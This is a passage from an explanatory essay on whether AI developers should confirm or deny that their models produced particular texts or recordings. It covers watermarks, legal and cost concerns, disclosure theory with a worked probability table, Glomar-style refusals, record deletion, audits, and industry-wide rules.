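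The fear of losing customers therefore looks exaggerated when few outsiders can read the watermark. More customers could leave Claude if Anthropic released a public text detector or had to answer anyone who asked, but neither has happened yet.

OpenAI says that starting in the EU lets it learn from real use, but this also spares most of its customers a mark they may not want.

### Lawsuits, keys, costs and users

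A company's lawyers may object to either answer. A yes can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a mistaken yes could harm a student, who might then sue. A mistaken no could mislead a court or the public. But a company can limit these risks by reporting only what it found, as OpenAI does when its checker returns "not_detected" instead of a no.

Silence also gives a company less legal protection than it seems to, because a court can order the company to hand over its records. Silence protects it best against people who can't afford to sue, such as the woman accused of theft.

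Developers have good reason not to publish the secret key, but protecting it is a poor reason for refusing to say whether their model produced a given output. The watermarking methods aren't secret, since Google has released SynthID-Text's code and OpenAI plans to make textGrain open source. Forgers can learn from a detector if they can query it thousands of times, but they learn almost nothing from the answer to a single request from a newspaper or a court.

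Marking text costs developers little. Anthropic says that its watermark uses no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed, and Slashdot reports that OpenAI's models scored about the same on benchmarks with and without textGrain. Investigating individual texts would cost more. If OpenAI received one request a week for every million of its billion weekly users, and each request took an employee two hours, it would need about 50 full-time investigators, who would cost about $10 million a year at $100 an hour. OpenAI could afford that, but a start-up with a popular app might not be able to, and even OpenAI would struggle if teachers could demand an investigation of every suspicious essay.

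Developers can also say they stay silent to protect their users. CEPA, a think tank, warns that a recruiter could discount a cover letter because of a watermark. CEPA also acknowledges that cheating is a problem. It cites University of Reading researchers who submitted answers written entirely by AI to real exams and found that 94 percent went undetected.

Unfair accusations are a real risk, but a developer's silence doesn't prevent them, since a recruiter can still rely on a style detector or a hunch. Users have a stronger claim to protection when the answer would name them, but a duty to confirm can exclude names.

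### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, why silence can be hard to maintain. Suppose that used cars vary in quality and every seller can prove his car's quality at no cost. Buyers assume that a car is average if its seller says nothing, so the sellers of better cars speak up. Buyers then expect less of the remaining cars, so the sellers of the best of those speak up too. This continues until only the sellers of the worst cars say nothing.

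If developers whose models did not produce a harmful text say so, people will conclude that a developer that stays silent is responsible. Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this inference fails if the silent party may not know the answer. He was writing about company managers, whose investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

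Suppose that people ask a developer about 100 texts and its model wrote 30 of them. It can establish the truth about 80 percent of the texts, denies involvement whenever it knows that its model was not involved, and otherwise says nothing. It will deny 56 of the 70 texts its model did not write and stay silent about the other 14, as well as about the 30 its model wrote. That makes 44 silences, and the model wrote 30 of those texts, or 68 percent. In general, if p is the probability that the model wrote the text and q is the chance that the developer can establish the truth, then

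P(model wrote it | silence) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

| Chance that the developer can establish the truth | Probability that its model wrote the text, after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

Silence therefore harms a developer that people believe to be well informed, but does almost no harm to one they believe to be ignorant. It also does little harm when people have little reason to suspect the company. If the woman accused of theft writes to a hundred developers and each has a 1 percent chance of being the source, silence from a company that can establish the truth 80 percent of the time raises the probability that it is the source only to about 5 percent.

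The calculation assumes that, for a developer, showing that its model didn't write a text is as easy as showing that it did. That isn't true of watermarks, because a missing mark seldom supports a denial. If only the company whose model wrote the text can establish the truth, and it prefers to say nothing, then every company stays silent and the probability remains 30 percent. Public suspicion will therefore not force developers to answer questions about text, which is an argument for a legal duty.

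It may do more for recordings. ElevenLabs reportedly denied that its tool had made the Moss clip, whereas the public learned from Pindrop that ElevenLabs' technology was behind the fake Biden calls. The theory predicts this, although two cases don't establish a pattern.

### Refusing every request

A developer can refuse to comment on any output so that its silence about a particular one reveals nothing. US government agencies sometimes do the same when people request records under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its efforts to stop reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had such records. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court required the agency to justify this reply publicly, in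 as much detail as possible, before judges would consider secret evidence.

The reply protects a secret only if the agency also uses it when it has no records. If the CIA said it had no records whenever that was true and refused to comment otherwise, each refusal would confirm that records existed, as in the last row of the table. A developer that refused all 100 requests would keep the probability at 30 percent, but would give up the 56 denials it could have made.

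Few companies would stick to a policy of never confirming or denying. When a false rumour about a scandalous recording threatens its business, a voice-cloning company will want to deny involvement, and after that its next refusal to comment will look suspicious. Unlike the CIA, which usually holds the only records that matter, a company also has rivals. If a recording must have come from one of three companies and two credibly deny it, people will infer that the third produced it, even if that company never comments. The policy would also be pointless for pictures from ChatGPT, because anyone can already upload one to OpenAI's public checker and get an answer.

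When the CIA refuses to confirm or deny something, it must show that a legal exemption covers the secret, and a judge can reject its argument, whereas a company that refuses to comment on a text usually doesn't have to give a reason. The company's secret is also less often worth protecting, since confirming that its model produced the text, without naming the user, mostly embarrasses the company itself.

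### The incentive to keep no records

A duty to answer could lead developers to store less. In the table, a company that can tell 80 percent of the time whether its model produced an output looks 68 percent likely to be responsible if it says nothing. If it had no log or watermark, the figure would fall to 30 percent, and the company could truthfully say it didn't know. A law that punished wrong answers but accepted "I don't know" would make deleting records the easiest way to comply.

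Outsiders could hardly tell a company that deletes chats to avoid answering questions about them from one that does so to protect its users, because both would advertise short retention as a privacy feature. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit. But if a company deletes all chats after a week, most of the evidence will be gone before anyone complains.

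Watermarks reduce this problem, except for heavily reworded text, because the evidence is in the text and the developer needs only the key.

### Making the answers trustworthy

Lawmakers could require developers to keep a minimal record of outputs for a fixed period, such as a keyed hash of every run of ten words, without prompts or account names. A month of ChatGPT's answers would produce about 33 trillion hashes. At 32 bytes each, they would take up roughly 1,000 terabytes, compared with 220 terabytes for the text itself. Hashes of 8 bytes would take up about 260 terabytes.

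OpenAI could afford the storage, but the record would not catch most outputs that had been thoroughly paraphrased, and it would conflict with the control the Code gives users over stored outputs. A requirement to keep the record for a few weeks would be easier to defend than one lasting several years.

Lawmakers could also penalise false denials. Suppose a company can save $5 million by lying about a text, and there is a one in twenty chance that somebody will prove the lie. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to make lying unprofitable. Fines that large would frighten honest companies too, so they should apply only when a company knew its answer was false or did not make a reasonable effort to check. If the law penalised false denials without requiring an answer, companies would have one more reason to say nothing.

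A developer that signs its answer can't later dispute what it said, but the answer may still be false. An audit can measure how often the answers are right. The auditor would generate texts with the model through ordinary accounts, mix them with human writing and submit them like any other request. A detector that finds 80 percent of the model's texts should recognise about 80 of 100 generated texts, give or take 4, so a result of 60 would show that the company had overstated its detector's performance or was withholding matches.

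Such an audit would not catch a company that usually answers honestly but lies about a text that could lose it a lawsuit. In high-stakes disputes, an independent examiner would have to run the detector or search the log. Audits and examiners seem better than mandatory records because they make the developer's existing evidence more reliable without requiring the company to store more of people's conversations.

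### A rule for every developer

Nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. If every company had to watermark its text, these users could not avoid watermarks by switching to another company.

Suppose two developers have 100 customers each. If only one marks its text, it loses 10 customers, 8 of them to the other company. If both do, each loses only the 2 who give up chatbots or download a model instead. Whatever its rival does, each company keeps more customers by not marking, so neither marks its text voluntarily. Under a rule that binds both, each loses 2 customers instead of the 10 it would lose by marking alone. This may be part of why companies accept such rules. In its statement of support for the Code, OpenAI wrote that clear rules give companies "the certainty to keep building."

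A rule that binds only one region removes only some of the disadvantage of marking text. Once OpenAI marks text across the EU, Rajtmajer, in the Czech Republic, can't avoid a mark by switching from Claude to ChatGPT, but Echols, in Georgia, can. Anthropic therefore still faces the disadvantage that OpenAI feared in 2023 outside the EU. Masnick doubts Anthropic's explanation that it has no durable way to limit the mark by region, since websites routinely restrict services by country. OpenAI's plan to start with EU users suggests that companies can limit a mark by region, at least roughly.

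Companies could also compete for customers by watermarking text weakly. EU law sets no minimum detection rate, so a developer whose customers dislike watermarks has little reason to make them stronger than regulators demand. Publishing each company's detection rates, measured by the same auditor, would make weak watermarks harder to hide.

A common rule also cannot stop people from moving to models whose developers ignore it, including open-weight models that anyone can download. Two analysts at the research firm Gartner expect some employees to turn to tools their employers haven't approved, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The rule doesn't change a developer's legal exposure either, since a company that confirms its chatbot invented an accusation can face the same lawsuit whether or not its rivals have to answer too.
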